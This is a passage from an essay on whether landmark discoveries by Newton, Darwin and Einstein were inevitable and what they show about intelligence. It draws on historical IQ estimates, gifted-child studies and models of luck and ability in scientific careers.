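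Gregory Radick, another historian of biology, argues in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), his book about the early years of genetics, that if the Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon had lived longer, Mendel's results might have ended up as a special case inside a broader science. Weldon thought that Mendel's followers paid far too little attention to how an organism's surroundings and its other inherited traits alter the effect of any one factor. He died in 1906 with his book on inheritance unfinished. Radick and his colleagues taught university students a genetics course based on Weldon's approach, and by the end of it the students believed less strongly that genes determine traits. The course showed that biologists could have organised the subject this way, but it doesn't show that they would have done so if Weldon had lived.

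Bowler and Radick challenge the inevitability view over how facts are organised into theories. Anyone who crosses the right peas and counts the offspring will find Mendel's ratios, so their discovery was probably inevitable. But how scientists arrange such facts into a theory may depend more on who is alive to argue about it, and a landmark discovery is by definition one that reorganises a field. A defender of inevitability can answer that scientists keep correcting their theories against nature, so different routes eventually lead to the same theory. That is plausible over a century or two, but premise 2 only concerns what would have happened soon. Hindsight also makes inevitability harder to judge. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* argues that people look back on the string of coincidences behind a discovery, find it too neat to be luck, and decide that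 the discovery must have been "in the air".

### Einstein's rivals

Someone else would clearly have published the theory of Brownian motion soon if Einstein had not. Sutherland published his formula for how fast a dissolved substance spreads before Einstein finished his dissertation. Smoluchowski published his theory of Brownian motion in 1906, explaining that he had held it back in the hope of better measurements until Einstein's papers prompted him to publish. A safe estimate is that Einstein was about a year ahead.

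For special relativity, the answer depends on how much of the theory one counts. Einstein had no lead time on the mathematics. In 1900 Poincaré explained how moving observers could synchronise their clocks with light signals and arrive at Lorentz's "local time". Lorentz published his equations for converting measurements between moving observers in 1904, with a few errors. Poincaré corrected them in a note presented in Paris on 5 June 1905, more than three weeks before Einstein's paper reached its journal.

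Neither Poincaré nor Lorentz took Einstein's last step. Poincaré continued to distinguish true time from the apparent time of moving observers, and Lorentz preferred to keep the ether until he died in 1928. Without Einstein, the new view of time might have been slow to arrive, though younger physicists were less attached to the ether and any of them could have reinterpreted the equations. Einstein wrote in 1955 that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905. A reasonable guess is that he was five years ahead of anyone else, and a lead of more than fifteen years would be surprising.

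Einstein had no comparable rival in proposing light quanta. Planck, whose work had helped to suggest them, argued against them for years. Most physicists accepted them only after 1923, when Arthur Compton showed that X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would. Somebody would surely have proposed the idea by then, so Einstein's lead time was probably no more than 18 years and could have been much shorter.

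Hilbert submitted a paper on the field equations of general relativity on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his own. In 1997 Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported that the theory in Hilbert's printer's proofs from December differs in important ways from the one he published in 1916, and they concluded that he had not anticipated Einstein. Some historians dispute this, because part of a page is missing from the proofs. The dispute hardly matters for premise 2, because Hilbert was trying to finish a theory he had heard Einstein lecture on in Göttingen in the summer of 1915. Hilbert might well have had the equations within months if Einstein had died that October, but not if Einstein had died in 1905, because he would have had no theory to finish.

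The nearest thing to an independent rival was the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, who published a theory of gravity in 1912 and improved it in 1913. It was consistent with special relativity, but it predicted that gravity does not bend light and it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Physicists might have lived with those faults for some time. In the 1950s and 1960s several physicists, including Richard Feynman, found that they could derive Einstein's equations by treating gravity as a field carried by particles. They already knew the answer, so this shows only that a second route existed. Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein agreed that others would soon have found special relativity, but doubted that anyone would yet have found the general theory. It seems impossible to estimate the delay without Einstein more precisely than 10 to 50 years, and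 premise 2 is more plausible here than for anything else he did.

Merton's idea of genius fits this record well. Matching Einstein's work on molecules, relativity and light would have taken Sutherland, Smoluchowski, Poincaré and at least one other person, and none of them would have supplied general relativity. They were also far from ordinary, and Poincaré was one of the best mathematicians alive. A discovery with a short lead time may therefore still have been hard. More than one exceptional person was in a position to make it, and the discoverer owes some of his fame to being first.

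## Do great discoveries show high general intelligence?

The rivals who came closest to the great discoveries, such as Leibniz, Wallace and Poincaré, were remarkable people too. According to premise 3, general intelligence was the main thing that made such discoveries possible. Newton and Darwin died before intelligence tests existed, so any score for them has to come from their biographies. The evidence is better for later scientists, because psychologists have tested some eminent ones and have followed gifted children into adulthood to see what they achieved.

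### Catharine Cox's estimates

The first practical intelligence test appeared in France in 1905, and Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published an American version in 1916. An IQ at that time really was a quotient:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A child's mental age is the age at which an average child can do the same tasks. IQ was calculated by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. Terman realised that he could apply this formula to dead people if he knew enough about their childhoods. He began with Darwin's half-cousin Francis Galton. In an extract from *The Genius Checklist* (2018) published by Nautilus, Simonton quotes a letter in which Galton tells his sister that he is four and can read any English book, add any sum and multiply by eight different numbers. An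 average four-year-old could name a key, a knife and a penny. Terman put Galton's IQ at nearly 200.

His student Catharine Cox did the same for 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850. Cox (1926), in *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses*, took them from the top of an existing list that ranked eminent men by the space they received in reference works. According to Huenestein (2025), in *Shifting the Spotlight*, a student thesis on the women in the sample, Cox kept only people whose eminence came from achievement and who had left adequate records. She, Terman and a colleague, Maud Merrill, each read the evidence and independently estimated two IQs for every person, one for childhood and one for ages 17 to 26. The estimates averaged 135 for childhood and 145 for the later period, according to Riot IQ's *What was Benjamin Franklin's IQ*.

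The estimates of Newton's IQ were 130 for childhood and 170 for early adulthood, and Cox corrected the second figure to 190. Her corrected figure for Darwin in early adulthood is 165, according to the copy of her table in the blog post *I.Q. de Genios / Geniuses* (2008).

Cox made the correction because thin records lower the estimates. A rater who knows little about someone's childhood has little reason to move far from 100. Newton grew up on a farm and left few records before he went to Cambridge, which probably explains much of the 40-point rise between his two estimates. Cox called her correction "a crude approximation" and thought that most of the results were still too low. She also warned that it adjusted for the group and did not give exact values for individuals, as Riot IQ's *What was Napoleon's IQ* points out. The correction assumes that the lost evidence would have been at least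 as impressive as the evidence that survives. That may be fair on average for 301 famous people, but nobody can check whether it is true for Newton.

The raters also knew whose childhood they were reading about, which Warne lists among the study's limitations in *What was Isaac Newton's IQ*. The problem is worse for Newton because the second estimate of his IQ covers the years in which he invented his calculus, and Cox cited that invention as evidence of his ability. The figure of 170 therefore partly reflects the discovery, and using it to explain the discovery would be circular. Darwin's estimate is less circular because he turned 26 in February 1835, seven months before he reached the Galápagos, so the raters could not count his theory directly, though they knew he would later produce it.

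Even an accurate estimate of this kind would not measure *g*. Simonton objects that Terman's test measured how early a child acquired basic skills that almost every adult has, while Cox's estimates often relied on skills that are specific to one field and rare even among adults. For example, a young composer received a high estimate for music, and Newton received his largely for mathematics. The blog post also subtracts 22 points from every estimate because intelligence test scores rose during the twentieth century, which leaves Newton with 168 and Darwin with 143. This adjustment is uncertain because no one has shown that the achievements in Cox's biographies became more common at the same rate as high test scores.

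Among Cox's 301 people, those with higher estimated IQs tended to be more eminent, but only slightly. Warne gives the correlation as about 0.25, so estimated IQ is associated with about 6 per cent of the variation in eminence (0.25² = 0.0625). Napoleon ranked first in eminence with an IQ of 145, while the Venetian historian Paolo Sarpi ranked 242nd with 195. Simonton's 1976 analysis, summarised in his *Select Publication Abstracts*, attributed the correlation to uneven records and to the way Cox's sample was spread over time. But *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain* (2009), by Simonton and A. V. Song, re-examined 282 of the 301 and found that eminence did rise with IQ. A weak correlation within such a group is little evidence for or against premise 3, just as height is a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional basketball team even though nearly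 everyone in the team is tall.

Einstein is not in the study, because he was born in 1879. He lived for fifty years after the first intelligence test but never took one, so the IQ of 160 that people often give him is not based on a test.

### Scientists and gifted children who took tests

In the late 1940s the psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent American scientists. According to *Roe's scientists* (2013), they included the physicists Luis Alvarez and Julian Schwinger, the chemist Linus Pauling and the psychologist B. F. Skinner. An ordinary IQ test would have been too easy to separate them, so Roe built three harder tests from questions supplied by the Educational Testing Service, which runs the SAT. She also gave her tests to doctoral students who had taken a standard IQ test, so she could convert the scientists' results to the IQ scale.

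| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical | 128 | 154 | 194 |

These scores are very high and come from real tests. The exact values are less reliable, because so few people score above 160 on a standard test that the top of Roe's scale must be an extrapolation. The scientists' careers may also have raised their verbal scores through decades of reading and writing. At least one of these eminent scientists had a verbal score of 121, and about one person in twelve has an IQ above that.

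Tests taken in childhood avoid the problem that a career can raise scores. In the 1920s Terman selected 1,528 children with an average age of about 11 and an average IQ of 151, and his team followed them for life. Many became professors, lawyers, doctors or engineers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys who scored too low for the study later won one. They were Alvarez, whom Roe later tested, and William Shockley, who shared the 1956 physics prize for work on the transistor. Simonton adds that the most and least successful men in Terman's group did not differ much in IQ.

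Critics often cite the two missed laureates as proof that IQ has little to do with great science. In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) suggest instead that Terman missed them because laureates are extremely rare and his cutoff was extremely high. Both boys scored well above average, and a child who narrowly misses the top 1 per cent one day might reach it on another. The same caution applies to Feynman and James Watson, whose reported scores were too low for Mensa, which admits the top 2 per cent. A single school test is a poor way to measure the intelligence of someone like Feynman.

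### The threshold claim

Some psychologists accept that a scientist needs a high IQ but hold that above a certain point, often put between 120 and 130, a higher IQ makes no difference. Roe's results are consistent with such a minimum, since they include no score below 121. But the evidence is mostly against the claim that a higher IQ makes no difference above it.

The idea that extra ability stops mattering above a certain level seemed plausible for a long time, partly because the tests were too easy to separate the most able people. Benbow (2009) notes that the top 1 per cent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200. By the end of secondary school, nearly all future scientists and engineers with doctorates score close to full marks on university entrance exams. Suppose two students would score 140 and 170 on a hard enough test, but both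 get full marks on the one they take. If the second later achieves more, a researcher will wrongly conclude that the difference had nothing to do with ability.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, solved this by giving the SAT to children of about 12 or 13. Most had been taught little of the mathematics in it, and their scores varied widely. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1 per cent, for more than 25 years. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) reported that those with higher early maths scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This held separately among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so better access to doctoral courses cannot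 be the whole explanation.

Of the top quarter of this top 1 per cent, 13.2 per cent obtained a patent, compared with 4.8 per cent of the bottom quarter. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) put the figure for the whole population at about 1 per cent, and say that the pattern holds after allowing for the quality of the university. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues studied 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before the age of 13. These people had been identified by a test alone, yet by their mid-thirties they had done about as well as 586 students from the best American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science, who had already shown years of interest and hard work.

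A study of young Finnish men supports the same conclusion. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched patent records with conscripts' scores on military tests. IQ predicted who became an inventor even between brothers close in age, who share most of their family background. IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that the model captured, and parents' education for 16 per cent, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017). For doctors and lawyers, parents' education was the most important factor.

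The 66 per cent is a share of the variation the model could explain, not of everything that makes someone an inventor. It also depends on what else the model includes. When Aghion and colleagues (2016) included the men's own education in an early draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland*, education accounted for 82 per cent of the explained variation and IQ for 17. Neither figure is simply wrong, because a high IQ helps people get an education, which then helps them invent. Family income mattered too, even though education in Finland is free. VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors* reports that men whose fathers had the highest incomes were about ten times as likely to invent something as men whose fathers had the lowest.

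There is no sign that ability stops mattering for patents and papers at any point within the top 1 per cent. It is not known whether the same is true of landmark discoveries, because they are so rare that a study would have to follow millions of children to include even a few people like Darwin.

### Why most able people discover nothing comparable

Two statements that sound contradictory can both be true: most great discoverers have very high ability, and almost nobody with very high ability makes a great discovery. Bayes's rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, shows how. Let H stand for being in the top 1 per cent for general intelligence and D for making a discovery of Nobel Prize standard. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million makes such a discovery and that 90 per cent of those who do are in the top 1 per cent. Then

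P(D | H) = P(H | D) × P(D) / P(H) = 0.9 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.00009

or about 1 in 11,000. For everyone else the chance is 0.1 × 0.000001 / 0.99, or about 1 in 10 million. High ability makes the discovery about 900 times more likely, yet 99.99 per cent of the people who have it never make one.

On these figures, Terman should have expected about 0.14 laureates among the 1,528 children he studied (1,528 × 0.00009), and he had an 87 per cent chance of finding none. He found none, as one would expect even if ability matters enormously.

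*Genius Revisited Revisited* makes this argument about Hunter College Elementary School in New York, whose pupils had very high IQs and went on to good careers but won no Nobel Prizes. It adds that early childhood scores overstate the later ability of a group selected for high scores. If childhood scores correlate at 0.6 with adult scores, children who average 150 will average only about 130 as adults (100 + 0.6 × 50), which makes a laureate in the group even less likely.

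The example also shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. If one person in a million will make the discovery, knowing that this person is almost certainly in the top 1 per cent narrows the field to 10,000. Something other than being in the top 1 per cent has to narrow it from 10,000 to one. If "main cause" means the factor that narrows the field most, general intelligence is not the main cause on these figures. But if discoverers nearly always came from the top 1 in 10,000, general intelligence would narrow the field to 100 people, and so would narrow it more than all other factors combined. The premise therefore depends on how far above the top 1 per cent threshold the discoverers' general intelligence lies, and tests measure that part of the scale worst. Roe's verbal median of 166 suggests that it lies very far above, while her spatial median of 137 suggests that it doesn't.

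### General ability, knowledge, drive and the choice of problem

The maths score in the precocious-youth study is itself a mixture of *g* and more specific abilities. In Spearman's model, the difference between someone's maths and verbal scores is

maths − verbal = (*a*ₘ − *a*ᵥ) × *g* + (*s*ₘ − *s*ᵥ)

If both tests give *g* the same weight, the first term is zero and only the specific part remains. Psychologists call this difference the tilt. A child with 700 in maths and 500 in verbal has the same total as one with 500 and 700, but the opposite tilt. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, found that among 2,409 people from the top 1 per cent, the total helped to predict whether they would achieve something creative, and the tilt helped to predict whether it would be in science and technology or in literature. Makel (2016) found the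 same in 259 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, so specific abilities still influence what people do with their general ability even at this level. By the age of 40, 37 per cent of this group had doctorates and 9 per cent had patents.

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is an extreme case. He had little formal training and lost a college scholarship because he neglected every subject except mathematics, yet he produced many important theorems, often without proving them. *Giftedness and genius* recounts that G. H. Hardy, one of the leading mathematicians in England, said after working with Ramanujan that if the word genius meant anything, he himself was not one. Nobody tested Ramanujan's IQ, but his college record is a reason not to assume that a gift for discovery in one subject must show up in all the others, as the word "general" in premise 3 requires.

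A person's knowledge can change a great deal while their general intelligence stays roughly the same. Newton had to learn higher mathematics before he could invent his calculus, and Einstein had to learn the geometry of curved spaces before he could write down the field equations. A defender of premise 3 can reply that general intelligence shows in how fast people learn and what they then do with their knowledge. This is a fair point about Newton, who went beyond his textbooks in about two years, but it is less convincing about Einstein, who needed Grossmann's help with the geometry and then three more years to find the field equations.

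Darwin's success depended more on drive. Wilkins (2009), in *Charles Darwin*, describes a long dispute over how brilliant he was, and considers his kind of intelligence clearly different from that of the great physicists. Darwin himself gave much of the credit to patience and industry. After rating 100 of her subjects on 67 character traits, Cox similarly concluded that "high but not the highest intelligence, combined with the greatest degree of persistence" leads to more eminence than the highest intelligence with rather less persistence. Her ratings are shaky, since the correlation between her two raters averaged only 0.53, and biographers like to describe successful people as persistent. But Darwin's eight years of work on barnacles almost certainly took unusual persistence.

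The effect of opportunity on achievement is easier to demonstrate than the effect of drive. Only eight of Cox's 301 people were women. Few women before 1850 could attend a university or join a scientific society, which explains the number much better than any difference in intelligence does. Some of the women in Terman's group had IQs above 180 and never had a career.

The choice of problem also matters, and scientists don't always make it themselves. Shockley worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, which wanted a solid-state replacement for the fragile glass valves in its equipment. An equally clever physicist with a different employer would have had much less reason to look for a transistor. Newton chose his own problems, and after inventing the calculus he spent years on alchemy.

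## What a person's best result says about ability

Judging Newton by the calculus leaves out his years of alchemy. This is acceptable under Premise 4, which is that an observer can judge a person's ability from their peak performance without also considering their typical performance.

### Peak and typical performance

In a 1988 study, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' typical and maximum speeds. The tills recorded how fast each cashier normally worked, and the researchers also timed the cashiers on a standard load of shopping after asking them to do their best. The two speeds correlated only weakly. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), which pooled research on many kinds of work, put the correlation at 0.42. This means that differences in maximum performance account for about 18 per cent of the variation in typical performance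 (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

Effort explains part of the gap between typical and maximum performance. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson gave 138 people an internet search task and found that motivation rose significantly under the conditions that called for maximum performance. When everyone tries hard, differences in effort shrink and differences in ability become easier to see. This fits the pooled research, in which ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance.

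That supports premise 4, but a maximum in these studies differs from a landmark discovery. The cashiers knew when they were being tested and had one short attempt. Historians pick out a scientist's best result afterwards, from a lifetime of work, and the best of many attempts is likely to be one of the luckiest.

### Small advantages that multiply

Shockley, the transistor physicist whom Terman's test had missed, became curious about differences in output while managing a research group at Bell Labs. He collected publication records from several large laboratories and found that most researchers published little, while a few published many times the average. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, contrast this with sprinting. Usain Bolt won the 2016 Olympic 100 metres in 9.81 seconds, and the runner-up was less than 1 per cent slower.

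In his 1957 paper Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish anything: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and make the changes the journal wants. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second and so on, then

output ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

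If the effects of eight steps multiply, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each step will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. An observer who saw only the output might think this person was 26 times as able, even though no single ability is more than 1.5 times the colleague's.

People with an advantage at all eight steps could still be very rare. Suppose that one researcher in five is 50 per cent better than average at any given step. If the abilities needed for the eight steps are unrelated, only one researcher in 390,625 (5⁸) has that advantage at every step. But mental abilities tend to go together, so such people should be more common than that. If general intelligence helped at every step, a modest advantage in it could produce a huge advantage in output.

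A single weakness can also keep a person from producing a great result. Newton was poor at submitting his work, and the *Principia* might not exist if Halley hadn't helped him with this. The lack of a great result is therefore weak evidence about ability.

Shockley's model explains how many papers people write, not how good the papers are, and it isn't the only explanation for the lopsided distribution of output. Readers of the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* objected that early success brings money and reputation, which make further success easier. That process could produce the same distribution from small initial differences, or even from luck.

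### The number of attempts

Simonton's account of creative careers starts with how often people try. In its simplest form, each work a person produces has the same chance *r* of being a hit, so someone who produces *n* works can expect *rn* hits. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r*, the chance that any one paper is a hit, is 1 in 200, a scientist who writes 20 papers has a 10 per cent chance of at least one hit, and an equally able scientist who writes 200 has a 63 per cent chance. Most people who looked only at their best results would wrongly conclude that the second was cleverer. The same arithmetic applies when a machine makes thousands of attempts and its makers report the best one.

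Eminent people tend to produce a great deal, much of it forgotten. Wang and Barabási credit Einstein with 248 papers and Darwin with 119. Thomas Edison held 1,093 patents, most of them unsuccessful, according to Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game*. Simonton's later paper, *Scientific Creativity*, cites a study in which even Nobel laureates had few high-impact ideas, though those who published more had more such ideas. Mendel published only seven scientific papers. On the figures above, he had about a 3 per cent chance of a hit, so careers like his should be unusual but not impossible.

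Even if all of one person's works have the same chance of success, that chance may differ between people. *Quantity and/or Quality?* found that in most fields the number of high-impact papers rises at least in proportion to the total. Where it rises more than proportionally, prolific scientists must also have a better chance with each paper. Ability may also affect how many works a person produces. In one version of the model, set out in *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance*, the chance of producing a new work in a given time is proportional to the person's underlying ability. A long list of publications would then be evidence of ability as well as of more chances to succeed.

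### Luck times a personal factor

Ability and luck are easier to separate across thousands of careers than in one. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They counted each paper's citations after ten years and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in the first half of their careers, but only because they publish more papers then.

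This could suggest that impact is pure luck, so Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every physicist draws papers from the same lottery. It failed. The best papers of productive physicists had more citations than the extra draws could explain, and people with one very highly cited paper tended to have others. The data fitted much better when the model gave each physicist a constant personal factor *Q*:

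impact = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the luck of the project, which everyone draws from the same distribution. For 95 per cent of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the *Q* calculated from the first half of their career matched the *Q* from the second half, within the range that chance allows.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets us compare how much each part contributes. The variance, a measure of spread, is 0.93 for log *p* and 0.21 for log *Q*, a total of 1.14. *Q* therefore accounts for 0.21/1.14, or 18 per cent, of the variation between single papers, and luck for the other 82 per cent.

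With luck on this scale, a group of equally able scientists will still produce a star. Imagine 1,000 scientists who all have the same *Q* and publish 30 papers each. The standard deviation of log *p* is √0.93, or 0.96. The best of 30 draws is typically about 2 standard deviations above the median, so a typical scientist's best paper has e^(2 × 0.96), or about 7, times the impact of the median paper. The best of all 30,000 papers is about 4.1 standard deviations above the median, which gives it e^(4.1 × 0.96), or about 51, times the median impact. Its author will probably become famous for a paper with about seven times the impact of a typical colleague's best.

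Real scientists differ in *Q*, so a paper like that is some evidence of a high *Q*. The best estimate attributes 18 per cent of the paper's 51-fold lead, measured on a logarithmic scale, to *Q*. Since 51^0.18 is about 2 and 51^0.82 is about 25, the author probably has about twice the usual *Q*, and luck accounts for the remaining factor of 25. About one physicist in fifteen has a *Q* that high. On this model, a spectacular result shows that its author is probably well above average, but it can't show that the author is one in a million.

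The rest of a scientist's record is much more informative than the best result. Sinatra and colleagues calculate *Q* from the average logarithm of the citation counts of all a scientist's papers, and they need about 20 papers to bring the error below 10 per cent. In a career of 30 papers, turning one middling paper into the spectacular one would raise the estimate of *Q* by only about 14 per cent. When they ranked physicists by several measures, *Q* placed Nobel laureates nearer the top than the citations of the best paper did, and the number of papers did worst.

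We should be careful about calling *Q* ability. Sinatra and colleagues say that it may also reflect education, employer or the size of a field, since the mathematics would be the same. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the findings do not require talent at all. In an older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them, so papers with many citations attract more. The 2021 paper shows that an upgraded version of this model could explain the same data. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) finds that the same division into luck and *Q* also fits careers outside science, but fame might affect success there as well.

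### Einstein's year and hot streaks

Fame cannot explain 1905, because Einstein had none. He finished five works that year, and at least three of them, on light quanta, Brownian motion and special relativity, solved separate problems of the first importance. Suppose that every physics paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that good, whoever writes it. The chance that at least three out of five succeed is

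10 × (1/1,000)³ = 1 in 100 million

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three papers from five. Even if a million physicists each had a year with five papers, there would be only about a 1 in 100 chance that any of them did what Einstein did. If his own chance of success with each paper was 1 in 20, the odds improve to about 1 in 900. A personal factor of some kind is a far better explanation than a run of lucky draws.

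That factor need not have been permanent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, examined 20,040 scientists and found that each person's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as chance would predict. A model with a constant *Q* can't produce this pattern, so they allowed the average quality of a person's work to jump for a while and then fall back. About 90 per cent of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and 68 per cent of those had only one. The most common length was 3.7 years. Scientists published better papers during a streak, but no more of them than usual.

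Hot streaks are compatible with the finding that the best paper falls at random. A streak can begin at any point in a career and usually includes the best paper, so the best paper can also come at any point. The papers closest to it in quality, however, will probably date from around the same time.

This result gives premise 4 mixed support. Liu and colleagues found that people whose ordinary work is better also do better during a hot streak, so a person's peak is some evidence about the rest of their career. But the peak overstates the level they sustain, and nobody knows what causes the rise. One good idea might yield several papers, or a short collaboration might go unusually well, though neither explanation fits all the careers in the data. Wang and Barabási use 1905 as their example of a hot streak. If they are right, Einstein's successes that year were not independent, and the calculation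 above counts one fortunate period several times.

A single lucky spell does not explain Einstein's career or Newton's. Einstein completed general relativity ten years after his miracle year of 1905. In 1916 and 1917 he worked out how light can stimulate an atom to emit more light, which is the principle of the laser, and in 1924 and 1925 he predicted a new state of matter in very cold gases. Newton did his greatest work in two separate periods, 1664–66 and 1684–87.

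### What else the same minds produced

Newton left about a million words of notes on alchemy and spent long periods at his furnaces, but he discovered nothing there to compare with his physics. His work on ancient history fared little better. He tried to date the voyage of the Argonauts, the Greek heroes who sailed for the Golden Fleece, by assuming that one of their companions had made a globe of the stars for the expedition. The equinoxes, the two points where the Sun's yearly path crosses the celestial equator, drift by one degree in about 72 years. Newton calculated that they had moved 36 degrees 29 minutes between the globe and the end of 1689, which gave

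36.48 × 72 ≈ 2,627 years

and put the voyage at about 937 BC, some three centuries later than most scholars had placed it. The astronomy was sound. The globe was a legend, and so was the voyage.

Darwin made one of his worst mistakes in 1838, the same year he had his best idea, natural selection. That June he visited Glen Roy, a Scottish valley with three level terraces along its sides, called the parallel roads. Other geologists had suggested that the terraces were the shores of a vanished lake, but nobody could find what had held the water in. Darwin therefore ruled out a lake and concluded that they were sea beaches, like the raised ones he had seen in Chile. He finished his paper in September, the month he read Malthus. Two years later the Swiss naturalist Louis Agassiz proposed that a glacier had dammed the valley and then melted. Darwin did not give up his explanation until 1861, when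 he told Lyell that his paper was "one long gigantic blunder". He had used slow changes in the land to explain what he saw, as he did in his successful work, but had not considered that ice could have dammed a lake.

Darwin's theory of inheritance, which he called pangenesis and published in 1868, failed. He proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the young. Galton tested this by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and breeding from them. The offspring showed no sign of the foreign blood. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travelled in blood, which was true but left the theory without support.

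Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified field theory, which was supposed to describe gravity and electromagnetism as aspects of one thing. A version he published in 1929 made headlines, but he gave it up within about three years. He tried extra dimensions and several new geometries, and was still working on the problem when he died in 1955. Most physicists had moved on to quantum mechanics, which he hoped the unified theory would explain.

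A defender of premise 4 can attribute these failures more to the problems than to the men. No furnace can turn lead into gold, because that takes a nuclear reaction, and nobody else found a successful unified theory in Einstein's lifetime either. In Sinatra's model, a high *Q* does not help when *p* is close to zero. This defence is reasonable for the alchemy and the unified theory, but weaker for Glen Roy, where Agassiz found the answer within two years. Anyone who uses it also concedes that success depends heavily on the problem, which is a reason not to infer ability directly from a result.

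Someone who had read only Darwin's paper on Glen Roy would have badly underrated him, and a reader of the *Origin* alone would have expected too much of pangenesis. The case for the ability of Darwin, Newton and Einstein is strongest when it includes their other successes. Darwin also explained how coral reefs form and became the leading authority on barnacles, and Newton built the first working reflecting telescope. Premise 4 leads to a roughly correct verdict on all three men, but largely because each had other successes besides his best result.

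### Who gets the chance

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who succeeded well enough to leave a record. Sinatra and colleagues chose their 2,887 physicists from a database of 236,884, and they point out that anyone who lasts twenty years in research has already survived many rounds of selection. Someone with a high *Q* and three unlucky papers may have left research before then. Prizes add another round of selection, because committees do not give the science Nobels to the dead, and people who make a great discovery late in life have less time to win. Wang and Barabási report that laureates' prize-winning papers tend to come early in their careers, unlike the best papers of other scientists. The laureates' other leading papers appear at random points in their careers, as other scientists' do.

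Many able people never take up invention. *Who becomes an inventor in America?* links patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, and the pattern was similar in Finland. The gap persisted between American children with similar maths scores.

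In the working-paper version of the study, Bell, Chetty and colleagues found that women and people from poor families were just as scarce among high-impact inventors as among inventors in general. If the most gifted people became inventors whatever their background, these groups should be better represented among high-impact inventors. The researchers concluded that there are many "lost Einsteins", who would have made important inventions if they had been exposed to innovation as children.

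The original Einstein had some help of this kind. His family ran an electrical business, so he grew up around dynamos and meters. When he could not find a post after graduating, Grossmann's father recommended him to the director of the patent office in Bern.

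## Comparing discoveries from different centuries

Opportunity differs between centuries as well as between families. Newton took up mathematics before calculus had been discovered. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange reportedly called him the greatest of geniuses and also the luckiest, because there is only one system of the world to discover. Measuring intelligence by landmark discoveries therefore requires judging whether finding calculus in 1665 and finding a new theory of gravity today are comparable feats. Later scientists have better tools, which make any given problem easier, but they also have more to learn before they reach an unsolved one.

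### Better tools and more to learn

A good first-year university student can do mathematics that Newton could not. The student can prove the binomial theorem, which Newton could only check. The ellipse calculation that Newton struggled to redo for Halley is now a standard exercise of about a page in mechanics courses. The student can do this because later mathematicians worked out better notation and rules, not because the student is a better mathematician than Newton. Theories also get shorter as people understand them better. Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in twenty equations in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside later reduced them to four. The time it takes to learn a subject therefore need not grow as fast as the subject does.

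The economist Benjamin Jones thinks that people have to learn more before they can make discoveries as knowledge accumulates. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) starts from the fact that nobody inherits knowledge as they might inherit a factory. Newton wrote to Hooke that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs. When there is more to learn, people can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, and narrower expertise forces them to work in teams.

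Jones found signs of both in American patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, though he could find birth dates for only a non-random subset of them. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example of the result. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

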